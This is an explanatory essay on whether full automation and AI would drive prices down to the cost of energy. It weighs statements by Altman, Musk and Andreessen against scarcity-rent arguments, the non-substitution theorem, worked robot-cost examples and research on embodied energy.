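# Would advanced automation drive prices down to the cost of energy, or would scarcity remain?

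## The claim that prices will fall to the cost of energy

Several people who build or finance artificial intelligence predict that it will make most things very cheap. They reason that much of a product's price pays the people who made, moved and sold it, and the people who made the machines they used. If machines did all of that work, the price would include no wages and little besides the cost of energy. Critics answer that something is always in short supply, and that people will spend their money on that instead.

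The argument assumes full automation, meaning that machines can do every task that people now do for pay, including building and repairing machines. To make bread, for example, machines would grow the wheat, drive it to the mill, knead and bake the dough, and sell the loaves, while other machines would repair the ovens and build new ones. No economy works like that today, and the argument is about what a loaf would cost in one that did.

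The best-known advocates of this view are Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. All three have a great deal of money in AI. They do not all make the same claim, and Altman's own version varies. In the narrow version, the price of what AI produces, such as an answered question or a working program, approaches the price of the electricity used to produce it. In the broad version, which does not follow from the narrow one, the same happens to most goods, including bread and cars.

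### The narrow claim: AI at the price of electricity

Altman told a US Senate committee on 8 May 2025 that "the cost of AI will converge to the cost of energy" (quoted in Luccioni 2025, *AI Doesn't Need More Energy*). He explained his reasoning a month later in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). If people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots could then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, which could build chip plants and data centres. As this happens, Altman wrote, "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". The words "eventually" and "near" leave the timing and the exact cost open.

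He also said that the average ChatGPT query in mid-2025 used about 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second. If queries were priced at the cost of their electricity, one dollar would buy about 29,000 of them at ten cents a kilowatt-hour.

Altman is describing marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. A cinema with empty seats has a marginal cost close to zero, since one more viewer adds almost nothing to the cost of the film and the building. A finished AI model is similar. One more answer takes some electricity and chip time, and chip time gets cheaper if robots build the chips. Training the model, like making the film, is an upfront cost. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (October 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that the smartest model costs a lot up front, while a much simpler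 rival can book the same hotel and hold commissions down. Altman replied that margins would fall dramatically on most goods and services, and that hotel bookings were not the way to pay for the best model.

Altman's slogan for the narrow claim is "intelligence too cheap to meter". *'Intelligence too cheap to meter' is AI's next frontier* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that he used it at the Federal Reserve in July 2025 and supported it with his own estimate that the cost of a unit of intelligence had dropped more than tenfold a year for five years. Gizmodo quoted him telling an infrastructure conference in March 2026 that people would buy intelligence "from us on a meter", like water, and repeating his wish to make it too cheap to meter. He conceded that the phrase came from the energy industry and "didn't quite work" there. The two descriptions have different implications for prices, because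 a utility that meters its product still charges for it, and even a very low price per unit can cover more than the cost of fuel.

Andreessen also holds the narrow view. In January 2026 his firm, a16z, summarised his position in *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* as being that the cost of intelligence is collapsing, but it did not name the cost of electricity as a floor.

### The broad claim: most goods follow

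The broad version of the claim is older than ChatGPT. Altman's 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" took its title from the long-running trend of computer chips getting more powerful for the same money. A year later, the host of GovAI's webinar *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* said the essay was about the challenges that follow if AI pushes the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. Altman went further in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that with abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Cause Massive Deflation* reports that at a town hall in January 2026, Altman called AI "massively deflationary" and promised that things would get "radically cheaper".

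Robots that can build a data centre can presumably also build a tractor or a house, which would remove wages from the cost of those as well. Whether energy would then be the only remaining cost depends on what other inputs a tractor or a house needs that robots did not make.

On the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast in November 2025, Musk described the far future of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where nobody uses money and people can have more or less what they like. Even there, he said, some currencies survive because physics sets them: "Energy is the true currency." His reason, according to the transcript on PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk* page, is that a government cannot pass a law and suddenly have a lot of energy. The idea that energy measures value has a long history in economics. In a post on X on 13 February 2026, reproduced in Finviz's *In Musk We Trust?*, Musk described a future system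 with no dollars, "Just mass and energy." Including mass gives his version two irreducible costs, energy and materials such as steel and concrete, whereas Altman's has only energy.

Musk's other theme is deflation, a fall in the average money price of everything people buy. He argued that "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output grows (Fortune, 2025). He repeated the argument in June 2026, as Rogelberg (2026) described in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money will stop being relevant*, and again in July, when he told The Economist that money would be meaningless within ten years. The magazine's article, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, reports his proposal that governments simply "issue people cheques".

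Textbooks write the relation Musk relies on as

$$M \times V = P \times Y,$$

where *M* is the amount of money, *V* the number of times a year each dollar changes hands, *P* the price level (that average money price) and *Y* the quantity of goods and services. If output rises tenfold and *M* × *V* only doubles, the price level drops to a fifth of what it was. The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes, objected that printing money for cheques causes inflation. Musk answered, in the account that Il Foglio (2026) gave, that it would not as long as the money supply grew more slowly than production, and that "The problem will be deflation, not inflation." But a treasury that can post cheques can also post enough of them to hold the price level steady. Deflation on this account is partly a decision about money, and it could fail to appear in a world where goods had become wonderfully cheap to make.

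The claim that goods will cost little more than energy is about relative prices, meaning what one good costs in terms of other goods or hours of work. Suppose a loaf of bread costs $4 and a haircut costs $40. If every price and wage halves overnight, money prices fall, but relative prices stay the same and an hour's pay buys what it did before. If automation instead cuts the price of the loaf to 40 cents while haircuts and wages stay the same, an hour's pay buys ten times as much bread, and a haircut costs a hundred loaves instead of ten. Under full automation, there may be no wage to measure against, so relative prices may have to be stated in terms of other goods, such as how many kilowatt-hours a loaf costs or how many loaves a month's rent costs.

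In his best-known example, Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the United States was heading for a world where a television that covers a wall costs $100 and a four-year degree costs $1 million, as Fortune (2023) reported. He blamed regulation, arguing that prices fall where companies can use new technology freely and rise in education, health care and housing, where innovation is "virtually forbidden". His version of the broad claim therefore depends on regulation allowing companies to innovate. He made a similar point in June 2026, saying in *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), a conversation with Navin Girishankar of the think tank CSIS, that many of the biggest barriers are institutional.

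### The opposing claim: scarcity moves

Advocates of the claim accept some exceptions to it. In February 2025 Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that the price of many goods would fall dramatically, while that of "luxury goods and a few inherently limited resources like land" might rise even more dramatically. When Cowen brought up rents with him that October, arguing that "land is land" and that the law restricts building, Altman agreed that housing "just looks super hard". Altman expected food to be cheaper within a decade and bet that health care would get cheaper too, whereas Cowen thought people would spend more on it because they would live longer and have more treatments to buy. At the January 2026 town hall, according to Serious Insights' *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter*, Altman gave building houses in San Francisco as an exception and attributed it to policy. The investor Vinod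 Khosla similarly qualified Musk's forecast, saying that money will stop mattering "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (quoted in Lichtenberg 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

Altman writes of "a few" limited resources, but the opposing claim is that these will absorb a large part of what people spend, so life as a whole will not feel nearly free. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) recently made this claim. It argues that even if advanced AI could make most things at very low marginal cost, scarcity would remain and only its kind would change. Its opening example is Starbucks. Coffee is easy to mechanise, and the company spent years automating its shops and cutting staff, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic mugs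 and comfortable seats with getting customers to stay. Starbucks sells an outing as much as a drink, so this one example cannot show how widely the pattern holds, but it illustrates the mechanism. Before industrialisation, buyers knew the weaver and the baker. Factories separated the product from its maker, and if machines make the product almost free, the maker's involvement may be what buyers still have to pay for.

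Economists call income that arises this way scarcity rent. It is the amount an owner receives, beyond the cost of providing something, because its supply is limited. A parking space beside a stadium costs the same to maintain every day, but on match day it rents for ten times its usual price, and the difference is scarcity rent.

A made-up example shows how cheaper goods could raise such rents. A household spends $100 a day, $60 on goods that machines can make more of and $40 on a home in a city that cannot expand. Automation then cuts the price of the goods by 90 percent, while money incomes stay the same. If every household wants only the goods it had before, those now cost $6, which frees $54. If all the households bid that money on the same fixed stock of homes, rent rises from $40 to $94, and each household still spends $100 for exactly what it had at the start. If every household instead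 wants ten times as many goods, it keeps spending $60 on them, rent stays at $40, and it is far better off.

The two cases differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one thing can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities people use, divided by the percentage change in the relative price that caused it. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of about zero, because people buy them in pairs whatever the price of each. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity. When the elasticity is below one, people spend a shrinking share of their money on whatever gets cheaper and a growing share on what stayed scarce. The first household above has an elasticity of zero between goods and housing, and the second has an elasticity of one.

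Advocates of this claim disagree about whether human wants are limited. Musk told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that AI and robots will "run out of things to do for humans", which implies that they are. Altman said at the Federal Reserve that "people seem to want unlimited stuff". If Altman is right, people will always find something else to buy with the money they save as prices fall, and the dispute is then about whether machines can make more of it.

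The same reasoning applies to incomes. A factor share is the fraction of total income that goes to one kind of input, such as labour, machines or land. Altman acknowledged in March 2026 that the balance between labour and capital is shifting (Fortune, 2026). Full automation could shrink labour's share to very little. Landowners, rather than robot owners, could collect much of the rest if robots become plentiful and land stays hard to replace, because robot owners would have to compete with one another on price and landowners would not.

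### What a price is made of

A restaurant meal contains most of the things that full automation might shrink, leave alone or raise:

- Labour: the pay of the cook and the waiter, and of the farmers and drivers before them. Slow tasks that nobody has managed to automate belong here too.
- Machines: the oven, the delivery van, and the factories that built them.
- Energy: gas and electricity in the kitchen, diesel in the van, fuel for making the fertiliser.
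- Materials: the steel in the oven, the phosphate in the fertiliser.
- Computing power: a small item today (the booking system), and a large one if AI runs the place.
- Land: the rent, which on a good street can be most of the difference between two identical plates of pasta.
- Status: what diners pay for a table that other people cannot get, or for a famous chef's own cooking.
- Legal restriction: the liquor licence, the zoning rule that keeps a competitor out of the street. This seldom appears as a line on the bill, since it works by raising the others.
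- Profit: the markup, or gap between the price and the marginal cost. A restaurant with rivals on both sides has little of it, and the only one in an airport terminal has plenty.

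## What goods cost when machines build the machines

A restaurant buys its oven from another firm, and the oven's price has the same components as the price of a meal. So does the price of the steel in the oven. Working out how much of a price would remain after full automation therefore requires tracing payments back through the suppliers.

In an invented example, a baker sells a loaf for $4. She pays $1.40 to her staff and 40 cents to her landlord. Another 30 cents goes to the bank and to herself as a return on the money invested in the shop, and she keeps a further 20 cents as profit. The remaining $1.70 goes to suppliers such as the miller, the power company and the firm that sold her the oven. Each supplier divides its receipts in much the same way. If each one passes on 42.5 percent to its own suppliers, as the baker does, the amount passed on falls to 72 cents in the second round,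 31 cents in the third, and less than a tenth of a cent in the tenth.

Tracing the $4 price back through every supplier shows that, ignoring taxes, workers receive $2.43, landowners 70 cents and investors 52 cents, and the remaining 35 cents is markup. Energy is not a separate item because the power company spends its share on wages, rent, equipment and interest, as other suppliers do. Full automation would remove the $2.43 paid to workers.

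### The price equation

Economists write this breakdown as one equation for each good. For good number *j*,

$$p_j = (1+r)\,(a_{1j}\,p_1 + a_{2j}\,p_2 + \dots + a_{nj}\,p_n) + w\,l_j + q\,n_j + m_j$$

Here $a_{1j}$ is the amount of good 1 used to make one unit of good *j*, $p_1$ is the price of good 1, and so on for all *n* goods the economy makes. Investors require a return of *r* on the money they spend on these goods. The wage is *w* and the hours of work are $l_j$. The price of a primary input, something the economy uses but does not produce, is *q*, and $n_j$ is the amount used. The markup is $m_j$. The part with *r* and *w* is the standard equation for long-run prices, as given in Petri's *Nonsubstitution Theorem, Leontief Model, Netputs*. The other two terms allow for rents and market power, and an economy with several primary inputs needs a *q* term for each.

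Prices appear on both sides of the equations, since steel mills buy trucks and truck makers buy steel. But there are as many equations as unknown prices, so we can solve them together once *r*, *w*, *q* and the markups are known. Solving them amounts to adding up the supplier rounds in the bread example.

Full automation sets $l_j$ to zero in every industry at once. If only bakeries automated, the baker would save the $1.40 she pays her own staff. Because millers, oven makers and truck makers automate too, she also saves the $1.03 of wages included in the prices she pays them.

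### The price of an hour of robot work

Imagine a robot that lasts 10,000 hours. Each hour of its work uses 0.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity and wears out one ten-thousandth of the robot. Building a robot takes 5,000 kWh and 2,000 hours of work by other robots, and electricity costs 5 cents per kWh. Nothing else costs anything. Writing *h* for the price of a robot-hour and *R* for the price of a robot, both in dollars,

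$$h = 0.5 \times 0.05 + \frac{R}{10{,}000}, \qquad R = 5{,}000 \times 0.05 + 2{,}000\,h$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives *h* = 0.05 + 0.2*h*, so a robot-hour costs 6.25 cents and a robot costs $375.

The 6.25 cents that an hour of robot work costs all goes to energy. The hour takes 0.5 kWh directly and another 0.5 kWh as its share of the electricity used to build the robot. Other robots also worked on building it, and the hour's share of their work is a fifth of an hour, which takes 0.2 kWh. The work behind that takes 0.04 kWh, and so on. The series 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … adds up to 1.25 kWh, which costs 6.25 cents at 5 cents per kWh. This total is the embodied energy of a robot-hour, which includes the energy used to make the robot and the machines that made it. If electricity became ten times cheaper, so would robot work.

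The table changes one assumption at a time and then all three together.

| What changes | Price of a robot | Price of a robot-hour | Energy's share of the robot-hour | Robot-hour if electricity falls to 0.5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $375 | 6.25 cents | 100% | 0.6 cents |
| Investors require 50% on top of the robot's cost | $429 | 8.9 cents | 70% | 0.9 cents |
| Each robot contains $1,000 of scarce materials | $1,625 | 18.75 cents | 33% | 13.1 cents |
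| Each robot-hour needs one minute of human work at $30 an hour | $1,625 | 68.75 cents | 9% | 63.1 cents |
| All three | $3,286 | $1.02 | 6% | 93.8 cents |

The capital charge compensates a robot's buyer, who waits to get the money back and could have invested it in something else. A charge of 50 percent is roughly what interest at 8 percent a year would add to the cost of a machine that works 1,000 hours a year for ten years. The charge raises the price of robot work by less than half, and that price still falls in step with the price of electricity.

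The $1,000 for materials is a scarcity rent paid to the owner of the deposit. It adds 10 cents directly to the price of each robot-hour, and another 2.5 cents because the robots that build robots also contain these materials. With this rent included, making electricity ten times cheaper lowers the price of a robot-hour by less than a third.

The minute of human work matters most, although it is less than 2 percent of the hour. It costs 50 cents directly but raises the price by 62.5 cents, because the robots that built this robot needed minutes of human work too. Strictly, an economy that still needs that minute is not fully automated, but the example shows how far prices can stay above the cost of energy when an economy is close to full automation.

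Together, the three changes raise the cost of a robot-hour by more than the sum of their separate effects, because investors also want a return on the materials and human time used to build each robot.

### When demand has no effect on prices

If nothing else changes, the price of a robot-hour stays at 1.25 kWh whether people want robots to build houses or peel potatoes. *Samuelson and the Non-Substitution Theorem* (Akhabbar, 2013) recounts how the economists Paul Samuelson and Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen independently proved the general result in 1949. They published it in 1951, and economists now call it the non-substitution theorem.

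Samuelson and Georgescu-Roegen took labour as the only primary input. If people lose interest in chairs and want tables instead, table makers need more workers, wood and saws, and the economy gets the extra wood and saws by moving workers into forestry and toolmaking. Every input ultimately comes from the same labour, so none becomes scarce relative to the others. Costs therefore stay the same, and no firm has a reason to change its methods. In Samuelson's words, "all desirable substitutions have already been made by the competitive market".

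The theorem requires constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles the output), a single product from each process, and enough competition to push prices down to cost, including a normal return on capital. The stock of machines must also have had time to adjust to what people buy. Under these conditions there is "one particular price structure for each admissible value of the profit rate" (The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, 2008), whatever people demand. The theorem's name can mislead, as Pasinetti argued in *On 'Non-substitution' in Production Models*. He accepted that changes in demand do not affect prices, but rejected the idea usually associated with this, that changes in prices make firms substitute one input for another.

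The 1951 version assumed an interest rate of zero, which Samuelson acknowledged ten years later, according to Petri. At that rate, each good's price is proportional to the labour embodied in it. Ahmad's *General Non Substitution Theorem Along Samuelsonian Lines* shows that a slight change to Samuelson's proof extends it to any given positive rate. Demand still has no effect on prices at a positive rate, but prices are no longer proportional to labour, because the price of a good made with more machinery includes more interest. In the robot example, a robot-hour costs the same as 1.25 kWh of electricity with no capital charge and 1.79 kWh with a 50 percent charge, although the energy embodied in it is unchanged.

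The proof does not depend on the primary input being labour. If energy were the only input that people had to pay for and machines could not make, and if there were no interest and no markups, every price would be

$$p_j = q \times (\text{energy embodied in one unit of good } j)$$

This is the broad claim from the previous section in exact form, and these are the conditions under which it is true.

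Relative prices no longer depend on energy alone once production requires a second primary input. Two goods might each embody 10 kWh, but one might also contain a gram of a rare metal. If demand for the good containing the metal rises, the metal's owners can charge more, and that good becomes more expensive relative to the other even though neither good's energy cost has changed. Kuga notes in *The Non-Substitution Theorem* that when there is more than one primary input, firms no longer use the same production methods regardless of demand. Musk's version of the claim already has two primary inputs, energy and mass.

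However, Petri points out that the theorem still holds when land is included, as long as changes in production do not alter which land earns no rent. An economy with plenty of equally good empty desert could keep building solar farms without paying anyone for the land. The same would be true of an ore so common that nobody can charge for the deposit, because a primary input adds to prices only when it is scarce.

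Production cost also cannot determine the price of each good when several are produced together. In Samuelson's example, hunting a deer yields both venison and skin. The cost of hunting fixes the sum of the two prices, and demand determines how that sum is divided. Similarly, a solar panel supplies power at noon and in the early evening, and its cost does not determine the price of power at each time. If power is short in the evening, it will cost more then, and there will be no single price of energy until batteries are cheap enough to close the price gap.

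### Why fast growth can raise the return on capital

The theorem describes prices after the stock of machines has adjusted. Petri criticises textbooks that treat production as if it took no time and started from labour alone, since growing corn takes seed corn and mining coal takes coal. Robots that build robots likewise need some robots to begin with. While robots are scarce, a robot-hour will sell for whatever users will pay. At $10 an hour, one robot would bring in $100,000 over its life and use $250 of electricity. Its owner would keep most of the difference until enough competing robots existed.

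In the example this would not take long. A robot that only builds robots finishes one every 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, and completes five before it wears out. If all robots did this, and the supply of electricity and parts kept pace, their number would grow by 97 percent every 83 days. A thousand robots would become a billion in under five years.

During that expansion, anyone who owns a robot can use it to make more robots and earn a return of 97 percent every 83 days, counted in robots. Owners will therefore not rent out their robots for other work, such as peeling potatoes, at a lower return. In 1937 the mathematician John von Neumann published a general model of this kind of economy, which makes all of its own inputs and reinvests its whole surplus. He proved that the fastest steady rate at which such an economy can grow equals its rate of interest.

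A high return raises the price of robot work more than once, because robots build robots. A capital charge of 100 percent raises the price of a robot-hour from 6.25 cents to 12.5 cents, 200 percent raises it to 25 cents, and 300 percent to 62.5 cents. At 400 percent no price is high enough, because the return would take everything a robot can produce and leave nothing to pay for energy. This is the same limit as von Neumann's, since a robot that builds five robots returns its cost plus 400 percent. The theorem requires the interest rate to stay below such a limit.

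No economy would grow at anything like that rate for long. Mines, building sites and permits would slow it, and people would want to consume some of the output. Their wish to consume gives a separate reason why fast growth raises interest rates. In a rule that descends from the theory of saving that Frank Ramsey published in 1928,

$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

where *ρ* measures how impatient people are, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *θ* at 1, growth of 2 percent a year goes with an interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent a year with an interest rate of 31 percent. People who expect to be much richer soon see little reason to save unless saving pays very well.

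The effect of a 31 percent interest rate on prices depends on how long the money stays tied up. If a robot works 1,000 hours a year for ten years, interest at that rate raises the cost of a robot-hour to about 32 cents, five times the energy cost. If the robot works day and night, it wears out in 14 months, and a robot-hour costs about 7 cents. Owners could avoid most of the interest on machines like this by running them more hours a day, but they could not do so with a house, a dam or a solar panel.

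### Electricity is also a product

The robot example took the price of electricity as given. But a power station is a machine too, and in a fully automated economy robots would build it. Sunlight is a true primary input, but it is free, so people pay for the panel, the site, the wires and the battery.

Suppose that producing each kWh takes only a hundredth of a robot-hour, spent building and maintaining solar panels. A robot-hour embodies 1.25 kWh, so producing one kWh uses up 0.0125 kWh. At zero interest, electricity would sell for 80 times its cost, whatever its price. Competing firms would keep adding panels until they ran short of something, such as sites, a mineral, permits or willing lenders. Whoever controlled the scarce input would then collect most of the price. If nothing ran short, the price would fall towards zero, and goods would be even cheaper than the broad claim predicts.

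The cost of energy itself divides into land rent, payments for materials, interest and markups. Interest would probably be a large part if growth were fast, because nearly all of a solar panel's cost comes before it produces anything. For a panel that supplies steady output for 30 years, each kWh costs 2.4 times as much at an interest rate of 7 percent as it would with no interest, and nine times as much at 30 percent. The growth that Altman and Musk expect from robots could therefore keep the price of electricity well above the cost of its physical inputs for as long as the growth lasted.

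### Older energy theories of value

The idea that goods are worth the energy in them is much older than AI. Its best-known American advocates were the technocrats, a movement led by Howard Scott that was briefly famous in the winter of 1932–33, during the Great Depression. They held that machines had made human labour a minor part of production, so wages could no longer distribute what the factories made. They wanted engineers to run the North American economy.

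The Technocracy movement's textbook, available online as the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010), defines the "physical cost of production" as the energy used to produce a good. The movement planned to add up the energy available over two years, set aside what new factories, roads, schools and hospitals would need, and divide the rest equally among all adults as energy certificates. If 100,000 kilocalories (about 116 kWh) a day were available per person, that would be everyone's daily income. A pair of shoes would be priced at the energy used to make it. Nobody could save, lend or give away certificates, and unspent ones would expire.

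In the terms of the price equation, the technocrats set interest, rents and markups to zero by decree, left out labour, and kept only the energy. Fezer (1938), in *The Energy Certificate*, a pamphlet for the movement, put human energy at less than 2 percent of the total and denied holding any theory of "value". He conceded that the certificates would not work in a society "operating under scarcity conditions". They would fail there because an energy price cannot ration something whose supply is limited for other reasons. A cottage by a lake and the same cottage beside a motorway embody the same energy, so they would have the same price, and some other authority would have to decide who got the one by the lake. The technocrats thought such cases would hardly matter because they believed there was a definite limit to how much people could consume. Altman and Andreessen expect markets to bring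 prices down, whereas the technocrats wanted to abolish market prices.

Robert Costanza, an ecological economist, tested a version of the idea statistically in *Science* in 1980. His argument for it, which he repeated in *Toward a sustainable and desirable future*, is that every production process needs energy, nothing can replace the ability to do work, and energy is the only input that crosses the boundary between the Earth and space in any quantity. In his view, labour, land and capital are intermediate goods that energy produces.

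Costanza used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to calculate the energy embodied in the output of 87 sectors of the US economy for three years between 1963 and the early 1970s. He then compared it with the dollar value of each sector's output. A straight-line relation with embodied energy accounted for between 85% and 98% of the variation in dollar output (an R² of 0.85 to 0.98). There was almost no correlation when he counted only the energy that a sector burned itself, or when he left out sunlight and the energy used to support labour and government.

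Costanza counted the energy used to supply labour by treating households as an industry that buys food, cars and heating and sells work. The energy in an hour of work is then the energy in what the worker's household buys. Robert Herendeen and David Huettner objected that this made a good fit between energy and dollar value almost inevitable. Wages are typically 30 to 50 percent of a sector's costs. If every sector buys that much of the same input from the same supplier, energy per dollar will tend to be similar across sectors.

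Costanza and his critic then tested the objection together. Costanza and Herendeen, in *Embodied Energy and Economic Value in the United States Economy* (1984), recalculated the figures for 1963, 1967 and 1972 without sunlight, counting only fossil, nuclear and hydroelectric energy. For 1967 they also replaced the true pattern of wages across sectors with invented ones. If the objection were right, almost any large wage bill should have improved the fit. The R² values, for the 85 sectors other than households and government, were:

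| Labour's energy cost in the calculation | R², 1967 |
|---|---|
| Left out | 0.39 |
| Actual wages | 0.87 |
| Wages proportional to value added | 0.83 |
| Wages proportional to all inputs | 0.46 |
| "Mirror image" (high where actual wages are low) | 0.01 |

Costanza and Herendeen concluded that the fit reflects something real about the economy, since adding labour could have improved it a great deal, a little or not at all. This answers the charge that the fit is pure arithmetic, but a different circularity remains. The tables record purchases in dollars and the model has one household sector, so a dollar of wages counts as the same amount of energy whoever earns it, about 23 kWh in 1967. The model assigns more energy to an hour of a surgeon's time than to an hour of a cleaner's because the surgeon's hour costs more, and to that extent the energy figure depends on the price.

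A high R² is also weaker evidence about relative prices than it seems, because large sectors tend to have both large sales and large energy use. In 1967 the output of households, the largest sector, was about 1,400 times that of wood containers, the smallest. Energy per dollar is the better measure, and it varied widely. In 1967 a dollar's worth of chemicals embodied about 100 kWh, and a dollar's worth of real estate about 9. Costanza and Herendeen limited the claim to broad sectors and did not expect it to hold for individual transactions.

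Herman Daly, in *Thermodynamic and Economic Concepts as Related to Resource-Use Policies*, denied that the physics leads to an energy theory of value. He was a friend of Costanza's and a former student of Georgescu-Roegen, and he thought economists paid too little attention to thermodynamics, so he was not hostile to the project. Costanza later moved some way towards Daly's view and wrote that "energy cost" was a more accurate term than "energy value".

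For full automation, the most useful number in these tests may be the 0.39. Prices followed energy in 1967 in large part because of the energy that went into supporting workers, and an economy without paid work would lose that link. Robots would use energy in the workers' place, and if people had to pay only for robots and electricity, prices could follow energy more closely than before. That is hardest to imagine in real estate, where a dollar bought so little energy.

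## How low energy and raw materials could bring costs

Making a tonne of iron from ore takes at least 6.6 gigajoules (GJ) in any furnace, because the iron has to be separated from the oxygen it is bound to. One gigajoule is 278 kWh, about as much electricity as an American household uses in ten days. Modern blast furnaces use 12.5 to 15 GJ per tonne, about twice the minimum, according to *Energy demand for materials in an international context* (Worrell and Carreon, 2017). Chemistry sets a minimum energy for making other common materials too.

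| Material | Energy used today, GJ per tonne | Theoretical minimum, GJ per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Iron from ore, blast furnace | 12.5–15 | 6.6 |
| Steel from scrap | 3–6 | close to 0 |
| Cement clinker | about 3.5 | 1.76 |
| Aluminium, electricity for smelting | about 50 | about 22 |
| Silicon pure enough for solar panels | more than 200 | about 30 |

The iron and scrap figures and the clinker minimum come from Worrell and Carreon, and the others are round industry figures. Clinker is the kiln-baked ingredient that makes cement set. Silicon has the most room for improvement because most of the energy used to make it goes into refining, and in theory removing the last traces of impurity takes very little. The minimum energy for scrap is almost zero because a discarded beam could go straight into another building. In practice steelmakers remelt scrap, which requires heating it to the melting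 point of steel.

Making a tonne of finished steel takes more energy than the blast furnace alone uses. IRENA's *Iron and steel* gives 24.2 GJ per tonne for the whole blast-furnace route in 2023. The average across all routes, including scrap, was 20.95 GJ per tonne in 2024, down from about 50 in the 1960s, according to worldsteel's *Energy use in the steel industry*.

In *The energy required to produce materials* (2013), Timothy Gutowski of MIT and colleagues examined how much further such gains could go. They set a target of using 75 percent less energy per tonne of steel, cement, paper, plastics and aluminium, and ignored cost. They assumed that every factory adopted the best available equipment and then technologies still in development, and that recycling became more common and more efficient. Together, these changes cut energy per tonne by 50 to 56 percent. Worrell and Carreon note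 that energy savings alone often do not cover the cost of a new furnace. Full automation might bring the savings sooner by making furnaces cheap to build, but cheap energy would also weaken the reason to save it.

### A car and a house

The US Energy Information Administration estimates in its *Monthly Energy Review* for September 2026 that Americans spent $1.51 trillion on energy in 2024. Dividing that by the energy they used gives an average price of about $15 per GJ, or 5.4 cents per kWh. The average includes both petrol bought by drivers and coal bought by steelworks, so it is higher than what most heavy industry pays.

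Estimates of the energy embodied in a car depend on how much of the supply chain they include. Counting the materials and the car factories gives around 100 GJ for an ordinary petrol car. *Sustainable Energy – Without the Hot Air*, by the physicist David MacKay, uses 76,000 kWh (274 GJ), from a study that also traced the suppliers' own purchases. For houses, estimates run from about 3 to 10 GJ per square metre of floor. A 2024 National Association of Home Builders survey of its members found that the average new house had 246 square metres of floor and sold for about $665,000.

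| | New car | New house |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied energy | 100–274 GJ | 740–2,460 GJ |
| Cost of that energy at the 2024 average price | $1,500–$4,100 | $11,000–$37,000 |
| Average US selling price in 2024 | about $48,000 | about $665,000 |
| Energy as a share of the price | 3–9% | 2–6% |

If the broad claim held exactly and energy cost the same as in 2024, a car would cost between a thirtieth and a twelfth of today's price.

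The rest of the car's price goes to designers, parts makers, assembly workers, dealers and advertisers, and to interest on the factories, taxes and profit. In the builders' survey, construction made up 64 percent of the house's price, and most of that went to subcontractors and the makers of timber, windows and boilers. The builder's profit made up 11 percent and the finished lot about 14 percent, or $91,000. Robots could do the building work, and competition among builders with robots might reduce the profit. The lot would still cost more than twice the highest estimate of what the energy in the house costs.

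### The share of income spent on energy

National figures suggest these percentages are about right. EIA puts energy spending at 5.2 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2024, including the petrol and heating that households buy directly. The share was 7.7 percent in 1970 and rose to 13.3 percent in 1981 after two oil shocks. It fell to 5.8 percent in 1998, rose to 9.5 percent in 2008 and reached a low of 4.7 percent in the pandemic year of 2020.

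This share depends on how much energy the economy uses per dollar of GDP and on the price of energy. Energy use per dollar of GDP, adjusted for inflation, has fallen fairly steadily since 1970, by about two-thirds in total. Energy prices have gone up and down, which accounts for the peaks in the share. They rose again in 2026, during the war in Iran. EIA's figures imply that American drivers paid about $3.10 for a gallon of petrol in January and $4.65 in May.

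*The Shrinking Economic Weight of Energy* (Pielke, 2026) uses a narrower measure, which counts fuel and the running costs or contract prices of low-carbon power. Spending on petrol alone was 1.52 percent of GDP in 2024, while nuclear, hydro, wind and solar power together came to 0.24 percent and generated around 40 percent of US electricity. The comparison makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is, as Pielke says, because it leaves out the cost of building the reactors decades ago. He also calculates that if the country invested 1 percent of GDP a year in new energy supply to replace fossil fuels, energy's share on his measure would rise from about 2.1 to 3.1 percent, since people would still be buying the old fuels while paying for the new plants. An economy of multiplying robots would have the same problem on a larger scale, and energy's share of its income would rise before it fell.

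### Would energy itself become cheap?

The best argument that advanced automation would drive prices down to the cost of energy comes from solar power. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the worldwide average cost of electricity from new large solar farms fell from about 42 cents per kWh in 2010 to a little over 4 cents in 2024. BloombergNEF's yearly survey found that lithium-ion battery packs cost $108 per kWh of storage in 2025, less than a tenth of their 2010 price, and that packs for power grids cost about $70. At $70 per kWh, a pack that charges and discharges 5,000 times adds 1.4 cents to the cost of each kWh that passes through it, before interest and installation. The International Energy Agency reports that in 2025 solar was, for the first time, the largest source of growth in the world's energy supply.

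American households have seen none of this in their bills. According to the EIA, they paid 5.7 cents per kWh in 1970, 5.29 cents in 2010 and 5.37 cents in 2025, in constant 1982–84 dollars. One reason is that solar supplied only about 7 percent of US electricity in 2024. Another is that roughly 40 percent of an average American power bill pays for transmission lines and the local network. The household price in June 2026 was about 18.3 cents in current dollars, so delivery alone would have cost about 7 cents even if the electricity had been free. Robots could string the wires more cheaply, but the lines would still require metal and the right to cross people's land.

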